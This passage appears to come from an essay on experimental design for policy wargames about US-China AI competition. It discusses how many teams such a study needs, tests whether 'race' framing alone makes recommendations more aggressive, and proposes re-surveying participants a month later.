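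Six sessions would be too few for this experiment. If 60 percent of teams chose an aggressive response when China was sprinting and 30 percent did when it offered a limit, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The same 80 teams could also test the experts' advice if 20 played each of the four versions. With a dozen people per team, as in RAND's Viral Uplift exercise (119 participants in ten sessions), the experiment would need nearly 1,000 people. With teams of five, it would need 400, fewer than Schneider and colleagues recruited.

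Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a government should respond differently to a rival that is racing ahead than to one that is offering inspections. A second experiment would isolate the effect of framing by giving every team the same facts about China and changing only the language. Half the briefings would describe a race with a finish line and a winner, and the other half would describe a long competition in which both countries keep improving their AI. If the teams that read the race briefings still recommended more aggressive action, the difference would be due to the wording.

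The researchers should also question participants again a month later. Officials are supposed to accept a scenario's premises for two hours and then set them aside. If those who had played the crash-program version now thought the real China was more likely to be running a crash program, the exercise would have changed their beliefs about China without giving them any evidence.
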